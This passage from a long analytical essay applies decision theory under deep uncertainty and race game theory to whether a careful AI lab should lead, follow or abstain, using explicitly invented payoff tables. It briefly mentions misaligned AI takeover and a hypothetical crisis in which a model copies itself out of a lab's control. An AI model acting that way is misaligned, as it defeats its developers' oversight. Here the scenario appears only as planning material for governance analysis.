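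The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result but said that total ignorance is not a useful starting point. People can still learn if they start with a range that includes almost every value, but not quite all of them. Halpern and Leung instead give each probability a weight that depends on how well it predicted the evidence. A probability that gave the observed event a 30 per cent chance gets half the weight of one that gave it 60 per cent. The lab then multiplies the expected regret under each probability by that probability's weight, so those that predicted poorly gradually stop affecting the choice. Halpern and Leung warn that this method is appropriate only if the process that produces the evidence stays the same, which is doubtful for companies whose leaders, products and legal duties keep changing.

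### Where the range ends

Halpern and Leung also object that an ordinary set draws a sharp line between possible and impossible probabilities. If the lab can't say whether *p* is 0.3 or 0.4, it probably can't say why the range should stop at 0.5 either. If the range stopped at 0.45, Abstain would have the best guaranteed expected value, at 55.25, and Lead would fail both Levi's test and maximality. A range whose endpoints the lab can't defend is therefore little better than a single probability it can't defend.

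*A note against the maximality rule* (2026) describes someone who puts the probability that an AI pause reduces existential risk at between 0.45 and 0.65. Suppose the good a pause would do if it worked equals the harm it would do if it backfired. Maximality doesn't let this person prefer a pause. If they raised the lower limit to 0.51, the rule would require them to prefer one, even though their opinion would have hardly changed.

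Magnus Vinding argues in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) that comparisons should therefore come in degrees. One simple version compares the midpoint of each option's range of expected values. A small change to either end of the probability range moves these midpoints only slightly. The midpoints here are 55.1 for Lead, 57.65 for Follow and 56.75 for Abstain. But these are the expected values at *p* = 0.35, so a lab that compared them would be acting as if it had a single probability. One reader objected that such a comparison can reverse when the same background consequences are added to both options. Vinding replied that maximality has worse faults, and that midpoints are only one of many ways to measure degrees.

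The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed another gradual rule in 2005, the smooth ambiguity model, which textbooks such as Sargent and Stachurski's *Dynamic Programming* (2024) now include. The decision maker gives each probability assignment a weight, μ, and passes each expected value through a function, φ, before averaging. The score of option *c* is the sum, over all values of *p* in the set, of

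μ(*p*) × φ(expected value of *c* at *p*).

If φ is a straight line, the model gives the same choice as ordinary expected value. If φ flattens as values rise, an expected value below the average lowers the score by more than one equally far above the average raises it, so options that depend heavily on *p* do worse. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the model comes to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

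Suppose the lab gives a weight of 0.9 to *p* = 0.5 and 0.1 to *p* = 0.2. If φ is a straight line, Lead narrowly beats Follow, by 59.9 to 59.7. If φ(*x*) is −*e*^(−0.1*x*), which penalises options whose scores vary with *p*, Follow beats Lead by 59.6 to 59.0, after converting back into points. Abstain scores about 55 in both cases. This penalty lets the model change the order of the options. Buchak's rule couldn't do that by giving catastrophe extra weight, because survival has only two outcomes.

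The model needs no sharp cutoff for which values of *p* to include, since a barely plausible value can have a tiny weight. But a lab that can't defend a probability for Effort will find it just as hard to defend weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If it could defend those weights, it could use them to average its probabilities into a single one, 0.47. The lab would also have to explain why humanity should accept a slightly lower average chance of survival just because that chance depends less on a disputed number. Someone who wants as many futures as possible to go well would use the straight line.

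### Effects that nobody has foreseen

So far the lab has been unsure only about *p*. Philosophers who study "cluelessness" doubt that anyone can compare large decisions even that well, because unforeseeable effects may be far bigger than the ones people have counted. Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that we can sometimes ignore such effects, because we have no reason to think they favour either option. In harder cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

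*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) combines this problem with the maximality rule. If the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable, few options will be better than their alternatives under every reasonable probability. Mogensen concludes that many priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, are in tension with apparently reasonable assumptions about decisions under uncertainty.

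DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, goes further by considering outcomes that people have never thought of or can describe only vaguely. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers many different futures, and a person can't give it a precise value without choosing arbitrarily how to fill in the details. DiGiovanni therefore evaluates each option under every plausible way of filling them in. If neither of two options is better under all of them, we have no justification for ranking one above the other.

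*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the argument's three premises. First, to prefer an option for its total consequences, we need reason to expect that we would give it a higher expected value if we were better informed. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such reason. Third, our understanding is that vague when the consequences include everything that happens to everyone, however far away.

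If this is right, a narrower range for *p* may not settle the lab's decision. At *p* = 0.6, Lead is 12.1 points better than Abstain. Suppose the effects missing from the table could shift this comparison by up to 15 points in either direction, on a scale that included the value of the whole future. Neither option would then be better across the whole range of possible effects, so neither the lab nor its critics could base their case on building's total effect on the world. DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide a choice, as can more local goals, where people understand how things work and have succeeded before.

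One common reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether these effects are good or bad on balance doesn't show that they balance exactly, and that each new consideration we discover should change our view of the ones we haven't discovered. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that being unaware of some outcomes is not fundamentally different from ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information but can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify what we are trading off.

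A competition for critics of the argument attracted 76 essays, some of which appeared during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, points out that it is unclear where to draw the line between an understanding good enough to support a best guess and one too vague to do so. This matters for AI labs, whose decisions lie between ordinary business choices and attempts to improve the whole future. A lab may have no idea what humanity will do in a million years but still know something about whether its rivals test their models properly.

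In the winning essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley accepts that probabilities come in ranges but denies that this makes every option equally defensible. If an option is not the best under any probability in the set, some lottery between other options has a higher expected value under every probability in the set, as a coin toss did when compared with the weaker version of Follow. Thornley would reject such options where we can identify them, and choose an option that is uniquely best under some probability. To find options to reject, he compares each with close variants on either side. For example, a lab that planned to stay exactly six months behind the leader would need to explain how that could be better than both five months and seven.

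The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, admired the argument but did not change their minds much. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (Aldred, 2026), one of them objected that being best under a single probability is "a very thin form of support". Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI lab might be best under one probability but terrible under another, where the best choice is to leave and campaign for a pause. The judge would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views. Lead has this kind of support in the invented example. It beats Follow by 0.9 points at the top of the range but is 9.9 points worse than Abstain at the bottom.

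## Testing how wrong the estimates can be

Some analysts would give more weight to Lead's poor result when *p* is 0.2 than to its narrow win when *p* is 0.5. They look for the conditions in which each plan fails and work out how wrong the estimates would have to be for that to happen. They call a plan robust if it is acceptable across many possible worlds or many errors in the estimates, even if it is best in none of them.

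### Running the analysis backwards

RAND researchers developed the best-known method of this kind, robust decision making, around the year 2000. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to reach better decisions instead of better predictions. Analysts usually predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, start with a plan, often the one an organisation already favours, and work backwards:

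- The people involved in the decision list their goals, their options and the facts they are unsure about.
- Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and record how each option performs.
- They search the results for the combinations of assumptions under which an option does badly.
- They revise the options to cope with those conditions and run the model again, or compare what a revision costs with what it prevents.

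The model shows what would follow from each set of assumptions, so people who disagree about the assumptions can still use the same results.

One early user was the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan would have increased groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent, but it ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about six uncertain factors. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

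The failures came from three conditions together: at least 10 per cent less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3 per cent in how much of it reached the aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than the agency expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well. Taking the same first steps but checking every five years for a growing gap between supply and demand reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also improved recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which failed in 25 cases. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped win support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change.

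RAND also studied whether a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance would cost American taxpayers money. Two government agencies had concluded that it would, but they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that almost any other assumption about Congress reversed that conclusion. Supporters of the build-to-steer strategy rely on a similar assumption about other people's behaviour when they say rivals would build just as fast without the careful lab.

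### A small version for the lab

To illustrate the method with the invented table, suppose Easy keeps its probability of 0.2 and Hard its 0.1, while *p*, the probability of Effort, takes eight values from 0 to 0.7. An option counts as acceptable if its expected value is within 5 points of the best option's. The table shows how many points each option falls short of the best.

| *p* | Lead | Follow | Abstain |
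|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9 | 10.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5.5 | 17.6 |

Each option is acceptable in five cases, so counting cases doesn't favor any of them. They tie partly because the steps are large. With steps of 0.01, there are 71 cases, and Follow is acceptable in 51, Abstain in 48 and Lead in 42.

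Knowing where each strategy fails is more useful than knowing how often it fails. Lead fails when *p* is 0.2 or less, and Abstain fails when it is 0.5 or more. Follow fails at both low and high values of *p*, but by smaller margins. A lab choosing between Lead and Abstain therefore needs to know whether *p* is closer to 0.2 or to 0.5. Learning whether *p* is 0.6 or 0.7 would not help, because Lead is best at both. The most useful research would look for evidence that distinguishes between the middle values, such as rivals' internal records of why they moved a launch forward or adopted a safeguard.

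A real study would vary the scores as well. Suppose rivals take little notice of a lab behind the leader, so that Follow scores 50 in Effort instead of 62. Follow is then acceptable only when *p* is 0.3 or 0.4, whereas with the original score it was also acceptable at 0.5 and 0.6. Like the water plan, it has a weakness that appears only when Effort is fairly likely and rivals also ignore labs in second place.

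The lab could then revise its options. For example, it could compete for the front but hold back each model until a rival had released one about as capable, much as Anthropic did with its first Claude model. Suppose this lowers Lead's score in Effort from 70 to 66, because the lab has fewer customers and less influence, but raises its score in Time from 30 to 42. With the original score for Follow, this version is acceptable in six of the eight cases and is the best option when *p* is 0.4 or 0.5. The new scores are also invented, and a lab that pays for its research by selling models might not be able to afford the delay. But researchers could more easily study how delayed releases affect rivals than settle whether careful labs should exist.

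### How far one estimate can be off

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a different test, info-gap decision theory. The decision maker starts with a best estimate and the lowest result they would accept. An option's robustness is the largest error in the estimate that still leaves the result acceptable. For the lab, it is the largest number *h* for which

the option's expected value ≥ the required value, for every *p* within *h* of the estimate.

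Suppose the lab's best estimate of *p* is 0.5 and it requires an expected value of at least 55. Lead has an expected value of 61.1 at that estimate and drops to 55 when *p* is about 0.35, so the estimate can be about 0.15 too high before Lead falls below the requirement. Follow starts slightly lower, at 60.2, but its value falls more slowly as *p* decreases. It reaches 55 when *p* is about 0.19, so the estimate can be about 0.31 too high. Abstain is already below the requirement at the best estimate, with an expected value of 54.5.

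If the lab requires 60 instead, Lead can still meet that target if the estimates are off by up to about 0.03, compared with only about 0.01 for Follow, so Lead is now more robust. This method favors Follow for targets below about 59.5 and Lead for targets above it. Even with Lead, a small error in the estimates could mean missing the higher target.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the method's most persistent critic, proves in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that it is a form of maximin. The decision maker chooses an option and a size of error, and that choice is judged by the worst value within that error. Sniedovich reports that Ben-Haim denies this on the grounds that an info-gap model has no worst case.

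Sniedovich's other objection matters more to the lab. The method searches outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so values further away don't affect the answer. Follow's tolerance would be 0.31 whether the lowest possible *p* were 0.1 or 0. But under severe uncertainty the estimate is poor and probably far from the truth, so there is little reason to search only near it. Sniedovich says that if the decision maker has good grounds to trust the estimate, the uncertainty isn't severe.

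He illustrates this with an investor who divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put three fifths of the money in the first asset. If both estimates are 20, the most robust choice is an even split, and the robustness score almost doubles. The lab's choice changes even more. With an estimate of 0.3 instead of 0.5 and a requirement of 55, Lead fails immediately, Follow tolerates an error of about 0.11, and Abstain tolerates about 0.17. Rivals' past behavior can't rule out either estimate.

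Hayes and colleagues, quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), share these worries and add that analysts measure errors in an arbitrary way. If the lab is unsure about both *p* and Follow's score in Effort, it has to decide how many points of error in the score are equivalent to an error of 0.1 in *p*, and the evidence gives it no basis for choosing.

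Ben-Haim (2012) defends the method by arguing that robust decisions made without probabilities are sometimes good probabilistic bets too. He is right about Follow and Lead when the requirement is 55. Follow meets it whenever *p* is at least 0.19, and Lead only when *p* is at least 0.35. Follow therefore succeeds whenever Lead does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the true probabilities are.

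The defence doesn't extend to Follow and Abstain, because Abstain meets the requirement only when *p* is at most 0.47. Each strategy succeeds in some cases where the other fails, so which looks more robust depends on the estimate. The lab could avoid this problem by publishing the three limits and leaving out how far each one is from its estimate. Readers could then compare the limits with their own views of how rivals behave.

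### Choosing what is good enough most often

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing as a general rule of rational choice. The decision maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) see the appeal of this rule when a decision maker has a range of probabilities. Levi's test and the rule of best guaranteed expected value both seem to give too much power to a few members of the imaginary committee. Robust satisficing takes into account how many members find an option acceptable.

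Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If each of the eight values of *p* instead counted as one vote for the option that does best under it, Abstain would win with four votes to Lead's three and Follow's one. Without Follow, Lead and Abstain would tie with four each, so including Follow splits the vote for building and makes Abstain win. Approval voting reduces this problem because a value of *p* can count as a vote for both Lead and Follow if both are acceptable under it.

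It works less well if "acceptable" means close to the best option, as it often does in robust decision making. Suppose the lab adds Sprint, the invented all-out push for a decisive lead. By the five-point test, Abstain is still acceptable in five cases, but Lead and Follow drop to four each because adding Sprint raises the standard when *p* is high. Minimax regret has the same weakness. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue against defining "satisfactory" by regret. A fixed requirement avoids the problem.

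Someone still has to set the requirement. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, defines a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad know of no account of what counts as small. Fixed requirements also leave open how strict to be, so the next table shows how many of the eight cases meet different requirements.

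| Required expected value | Lead | Follow | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 55 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 60 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 65 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Follow and Abstain tie at 50, Follow wins at 55, Follow and Lead tie at 60, and Lead wins at 65. People who use the rule therefore have to argue about how much survival is enough instead of about the probability of Effort.

The lab may not have avoided probabilities either. By counting the eight values equally, it seems to treat them as equally likely. If so, it could skip the counting and use their average, 0.35, which favours Follow. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer. Perhaps the whole range is the right response to poor evidence, rather than a set of rival guesses at one correct probability. In that case, measuring how much of the range supports an option doesn't amount to assigning probabilities. They are unsure how persuasive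 this is, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", as if a correct one existed. The answer fails when an analyst counts possible worlds instead of probability values, because exactly one of those worlds is real.

The rule is hard to justify by its results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that these tools are recent and that people use them for decisions whose effects will take decades to appear. The water agency's customers agreed on a plan, which is an achievement, but their agreement doesn't show that the plan was right.

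### What chance of catastrophe is acceptable

A lab that requires 55 accepts a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe. Few people would ordinarily call that acceptable, and it looks good enough here only because all the invented options are so dangerous. If the lab required 99, every option would fail at every value of *p*. The test would then give the lab no reason to choose any of them, but a good reason to look for options that no lab has on its own. The invented general halt, which only a government could order, has an expected value of between 77 and 81, which is much better but still leaves about a one in five chance of catastrophe.

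The lab could instead call building acceptable only if it leaves humanity at least as safe as abstaining would. Follow passes this test when *p* is above about 0.32, and Lead passes when *p* is above about 0.38. This seems the fairest test of the build-to-steer strategy, because its supporters claim that a careful lab reduces the overall risk. It also doesn't require anyone to choose a tolerable chance of extinction. But it again requires an estimate of *p*, and a lab could pass while the world remained extremely dangerous.

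Another possibility is to limit how much risk the lab may add in return for the other benefits of AI. With about 8 billion people alive, adding even 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction means 8 million more deaths on average. Risk also accumulates over time, so the 1 per cent monthly limit in Gan's scenario would allow a risk of about 11 per cent over a year.

Whoever sets the level can influence the decision. In the invented example, a lab that wanted to lead could require 65, and one that wanted to follow could require 55. The lab's owners would also receive much of the profit from building, while everyone would share the danger. The water agency was better placed to set its own standard, because it served the people who would bear the consequences of a failure, and some of them took part in the workshops.

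People would still have different values even if they all accepted the same estimates. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist might weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants senior officials to define how much risk public bodies will take with AI. An elected government has a better claim than a company's board to decide how much risk to accept in frontier development, because voters can remove the government. But its claim is incomplete because a catastrophe would also kill people in other countries, who had no vote.

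Agreement between governments would therefore be the best basis for a limit. Until governments agree, a lab could at least publish its requirement before running the analysis and let outsiders challenge it. Publishing might also help labs cooperate. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players could pay to prevent a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed. Mengesha sees a similar weakness in AI safety, where developers disagree about what risk is unacceptable and can't see how others would respond. The comparison is imperfect because the players were unsure about a fact, while the acceptable level of AI risk is something people have to decide.

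### Applications to AI so far

No published study appears to test a frontier lab's choice between leading, following and abstaining across a large set of modelled futures. Recent work on AI uses the general idea of robustness, but mostly for other decisions.

Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different approach. For frontier labs, these include safety research and the capacity to evaluate models. The advice is sensible, but a lab could follow it whichever of the three options it chooses, so it doesn't settle how close to the frontier a lab should be.

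Mengesha, who deals more directly with labs, thinks their safety policies are good at controlling each company's own releases but weak at handling events that involve several organisations. He suggests a public registry of imagined crises, such as a model that copies itself out of a lab's control but fails to improve itself. Labs, cloud providers and government agencies would say in advance what they would do, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between their plans. This would be a good way to find failures that no single lab would notice. The registry is still a proposal, and it assumes that frontier labs exist.

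Other RAND work is about governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to recommend an American response to a crisis. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States aim to avoid strategic disaster however the technology develops, and keep its long-term options open. The strategy aims neither to win the AGI race nor to slow it, so it doesn't address whether a careful lab should join.

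The forum series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* encourages AI governance researchers to use simulation models for this kind of work. A climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), shows how much a full analysis involves. It assembled 100 different model structures from published work, used them to produce candidate policies, and ranked the policies by their largest regret across a range of futures.

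AI researchers have far fewer models to draw on. Gan's model of competing labs is one possible starting point, but it leaves out the mechanism of Effort, so an extra lab would look harmful in every run. A useful model would have to let rivals both copy a careful lab and race against it.

A lab could try a rougher version without waiting for such a model. It could describe a few dozen possible futures, state in advance what would count as failure, and pay its strongest critics to add cases in which its plan goes wrong.

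## When rivals reason the same way

The water agency in California could treat rainfall as a given, because the weather doesn't respond to anyone's plans. The tables so far have treated a lab's competitors the same way, with their copying the lab or speeding up because of it as facts about the world whose likelihood the lab tries to estimate. But competitors also make plans based partly on what they expect the lab to do.

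This complicates the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. A company may be right that its rivals will build it whether or not the company does, but its rivals can say the same about it. If each company builds only because it expects the others to, their predictions all come true, even though they might all have held back if they had expected restraint.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose between building at the frontier and holding back. Each cares only about avoiding catastrophe and thinks it is the more careful of the two. The table shows either lab's estimate of the chances in 100 of avoiding catastrophe. The figures are again invented.

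| This lab's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 30 |
| Build | 55 | 40 |

Both labs think the world is safest if neither builds. If only one builds, each wants to be the one, because it trusts itself more than its rival. If the rival builds, each thinks that building too raises the chance of survival from 30 to 40 percent, which is a simple form of the build-to-steer argument.

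Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back has an expected value of 60*q* + 30(1 − *q*), or 30 + 30*q*. Building has an expected value of 55*q* + 40(1 − *q*), or 40 + 15*q*. The two are equal when *q* is two thirds, so a lab should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least that likely to do the same.

A lab that can't estimate *q* might use a decision rule that doesn't need it. Under maximin, the lab builds, because the worst score for building is 40 and the worst for holding back is 30. It also builds under minimax regret, because building scores at most 5 points below the lab's best choice, while holding back can score 10 points below it. If both labs follow either rule correctly, they both build and have a 40 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, when they could have had a 60 per cent chance by both holding back.

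In the single-lab table, maximin picked Abstain because staying out scored slightly higher than building in the worst case, Hard. Here the worst case is that the rival builds alone, so under the same cautious rule both labs build at the frontier.

Game theorists call a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Leaving aside random choices, this game has two equilibria, one in which both labs hold back and one in which both build. It therefore differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a RAND study that models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, while the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that description.

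The answer depends on what the labs' owners want. Suppose the owners of each lab value being alone at the frontier as much as 8 extra points of survival. Building while the rival holds back is then worth 63 to them, more than the 60 from mutual restraint. Building becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so a lab would build even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

Whether a firm prefers to stop when its rival stops also depends on how dangerous the technology is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress brings profits but also risks a disaster that would permanently end profits for both. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps developing whatever the other does. When it is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops, as in the game above.

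Some public statements fit the second case. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Neither man risked much by saying so, because nobody was offering them a pause. By November, Amodei was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible.

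### Why each lab expects the other to build

The labs in the invented example race only because each believes it is more careful than the other, which can't be true of both. Suppose instead that they are equally careful, and that the chance of avoiding catastrophe if only one builds is 42.5 per cent, halfway between 55 and 30. Each lab then does better by holding back whatever its rival does, because holding back raises the chance from 42.5 to 60 per cent if the rival holds back, and from 40 to 42.5 per cent if the rival builds. Two labs that knew this would both hold back without needing to trust each other.

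A lab that uses the argument should therefore explain why it thinks the gap is so large. The leading American labs have received similar safety grades, so a 25-point difference between them is hard to defend. A lab may have better reason to fear less careful developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes probably couldn't afford a frontier model today, but it might take only one to cause a catastrophe.

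A lab with more rivals also needs to trust each one more before it will hold back. Suppose a lab has four rivals and thinks that if any of them builds, holding back will leave only a 30 per cent chance of survival. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. This is just below the two thirds that the lab requires, so it builds, even though it thinks each rival will probably hold back.

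The fact that rivals are building is weak evidence that they would build regardless, because nobody has observed what they would have done if they had expected others to hold back. Yet once everyone is building, each company can point to the others as proof that it was right.

Fear of catastrophe may not stop rivals from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, so the harm cancels out when each one compares moving first with moving second, leaving only the fear of losing the race. This reasoning holds if the danger is about the same whoever moves first. A lab that could make the outcome much safer by waiting would still have a reason to wait.

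### Adding a careful competitor

Much of the formal work on AI races starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams with different capabilities decide how much effort to put into safety, and that effort lowers their performance. The best-performing team always wins, and the more effort it put into safety, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

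Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a version with two countries. A country with capability *x* that chooses safety level *s* has a performance of *k* = *x* − *s*. Its chance of beating a rival with performance *k*′ is

*e*^(*mk*) ÷ (*e*^(*mk*) + *e*^(*mk*′)).

The number *m* measures how much performance determines the winner. When *m* is zero, the winner is random, so neither country gains anything by neglecting safety. As *m* grows, even a small lead becomes enough to win, as in the original model, and the race usually becomes more dangerous.

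Learning a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Countries compete less when they discover that they are far apart in capability, but cut back on safety to win when they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is very decisive. They also describe a case in which ignorance made things worse. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 of these missiles, compared with its own 40.

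In this model, a careful lab has some reason to worry about entering the race. If it comes close to an existing leader, the leader has less room for safety, however well the newcomer behaves. This weakens the case for Follow, which scored well in the earlier table because staying behind seemed to do less damage. A follower three months behind may put more pressure on the leader than one a year behind, especially if it might try to overtake. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's safety matters too, because each country gets less benefit from its own precautions and so takes fewer. If a losing developer's AI can cause a catastrophe, a careful winner protects the world less than the original model implies.

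*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed, which improves the chance of being first. When the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race, even though each expects reaching AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that they race "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that stayed out would still suffer any catastrophe the others caused, so it may as well try to win.

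These results count against a careful lab that adds one more competitor for the same prize. They don't apply in the same way to a lab that replaces a careless one, because the number of competitors stays the same. The model also supports one kind of newcomer, a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed, because such a project could lead private firms to be more cautious. A safety-focused lab that has to win customers to pay for its research only partly fits that description.

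Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model of three competing labs, this effect is limited. If one lab slows almost to a stop, the other two cut capabilities research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A rule that slowed all three to the same extent would reduce that chance to 6 per cent.

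The same model raises a difficulty for Effort, the world in which a careful lab's methods make everyone safer. Suppose a better method makes every lab's safety research 25 per cent more productive. If the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But because each month of delay now removes less danger, they speed up, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent, so their extra speed cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Under different assumptions, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches the more hopeful result that faster progress in safety makes it easier for firms to sustain a slower pace, because they gain less by racing.

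Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may rush to deploy AI when moving first has large advantages, but may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. When rivals are waiting to learn, a careful lab might do more good by publishing what went wrong with its own systems than by trying to slow others down.

### Spending a lead on safety

A supporter of Lead could reply that a careful lab changes the game by getting ahead, because it can then use some of its lead to make its systems safer. The race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues shows how this could work. Give winning safely a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0. Losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − *η*, so *η* measures how much the competitors mind losing. If both know each other's capabilities and the better performer always wins, a leader with a lead of *Δ* chooses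 a safety level of

*Δ* ÷ *η*, up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 minus that safety level. Suppose *η* is 0.5. With a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, the chance falls to 20 per cent, and with a lead of 0.5 it disappears. If *η* is 1, meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.4 leaves a 60 per cent chance. A small lead therefore produces little safety, and even less when the leader thinks losing would be terrible, as a lab does if it regards its rivals as reckless.

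The leader also has to know that it is ahead. If rivals keep their best models secret, a lab with a year's lead may behave as if it had only a month's.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that whether the leading firm pauses depends on how far behind safety research is. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leader's capabilities get ahead of safety research. If the gap is small, the leader may pause until safety research catches up, even though this lets the other firm draw level. If the gap is large, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would cost too much profit and its existing systems would stay dangerous in the meantime.

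A firm's best pace can also depend on its rival's. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Both firms can settle into racing if the rate of disaster under racing is no more than (1 − *g*)*α*. They can settle into a safe pace if that rate is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). In one example *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the limits are 1 and 0.5. The rate of disaster is 0.9, so either pattern can last. If its rival is determined to race, a leader that slows down earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but a firm that cares only about profit will race to avoid it.

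A safety-focused lab might accept a loss of that size, and Amodei says Anthropic has given up parts of its commercial lead before. Gan's model gives some idea of how much such values could matter. If all three labs counted the full danger from their own research, instead of a third of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent, even though they still competed for the same prize. But that requires every lab to have those values. With one restrained lab, the chance was 57 per cent.

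A lab must gain a lead before it can use it for safety work. If it gets ahead by releasing better models sooner, its rivals have more reason to hurry, and the lead may be gone by the time safety work matters most. To defend Lead on these grounds, a lab would need to say how large a lead it expects to have, how it will know it has that lead, and how much of it it will give up for safety.

### Making it safe to hold back

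For both labs in the two-lab game to hold back, each needs good reason to believe that the other will, but neither has to become more altruistic. A conditional promise can reduce the trust required. Suppose a lab promises to hold back for as long as its rival does, and can check whether the rival is building. If it is, the lab starts building too, slightly late, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 38 per cent instead of 40. Holding back is then the better choice whenever *q* is above about 29 per cent, down from 67. If the lab found out so late that the chance fell to 33 per cent, *q* would have to be above about 58 per cent.

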